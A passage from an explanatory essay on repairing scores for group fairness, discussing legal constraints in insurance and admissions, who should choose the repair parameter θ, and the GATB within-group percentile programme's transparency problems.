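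Leaving sex out of the calculation is safer. The European Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. Zehlike and colleagues worry that an insurer may be unable to show this for a model it cannot explain, so they recommend bringing the distributions together. Their concern is reasonable, but it calls for a different remedy, such as a model with factors the insurer can defend. In the US, insurance pricing rules vary by state.

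When Zehlike and colleagues wrote about college admissions in 2017, US law still allowed colleges to consider race as part of a review of the whole applicant. In 2023 the Supreme Court held race-conscious admissions at two universities unconstitutional (HR Dive, 2026). Repairing scores by race uses race more mechanically than the programmes the court rejected, so no positive θ looks legally safe. Federal pressure towards parity has also weakened. In July 2026 the Education Department dropped its rule against school policies with unequal effects, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

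In most of these settings, the legal problem arises because every rank-matching repair uses a separate map for each group. A rule that doesn't use the applicant's group avoids that problem but reorders people within groups. Its designer could still face a claim of intentional discrimination if they built it to shift jobs or loans towards one race.

### Who sets θ and who does the repair

A bank that sets its own θ has an interest in the result. Zehlike and colleagues therefore have the scoring company produce the raw scores, an impartial body choose θ and repair the scores, and the bank then apply its cutoff to the repaired scores. Ideally, legislators would guide the choice of θ after a public debate. The impartial body could be a private firm, like a financial auditor, or a government agency. Zehlike and colleagues concede that either could have conflicts of interest or come under the influence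 of the industry it serves.

Hacker and colleagues describe a lighter arrangement. Decision makers would choose θ within the limits of discrimination law, and legislators, regulators or courts would set thresholds or exact values only in areas such as education and housing. They add that rejected applicants can rarely check the outcome themselves. EU discrimination law gives people who merely suspect bias no general right to see the model or its data. Data protection authorities can audit a system and impose fines, but they lack staff and sometimes technical skill.

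The GATB programme shows how a public body can repair scores and still lose public trust. In 1989 a handout told one Virginia applicant that his score of 50 meant he had outscored 49% of people nationwide, according to Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), although the percentile compared him only with his own group. The academy's committee called it deceptive not to tell applicants about the separate groups. Employers received an explanation of the method but not the conversion tables, so they could easily assume that two people with the same percentile had done equally well on the test.

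The committee's remedy was to report two numbers for each person. One was the within-group percentile, with the group named. The other was the chance of being a better-than-average worker, which came from the raw score and allowed for the weakness of the test:

| Within-group percentile | Chance for a Black applicant | Chance for a white or Asian applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 40% |
| 50 | 40% | 50% |
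| 84 | 50% | 60% |

An employer could then see how much the repair had changed and how little the test could predict. Reporting the second number would also have undermined the repair by letting any employer who preferred the raw ranking restore it.
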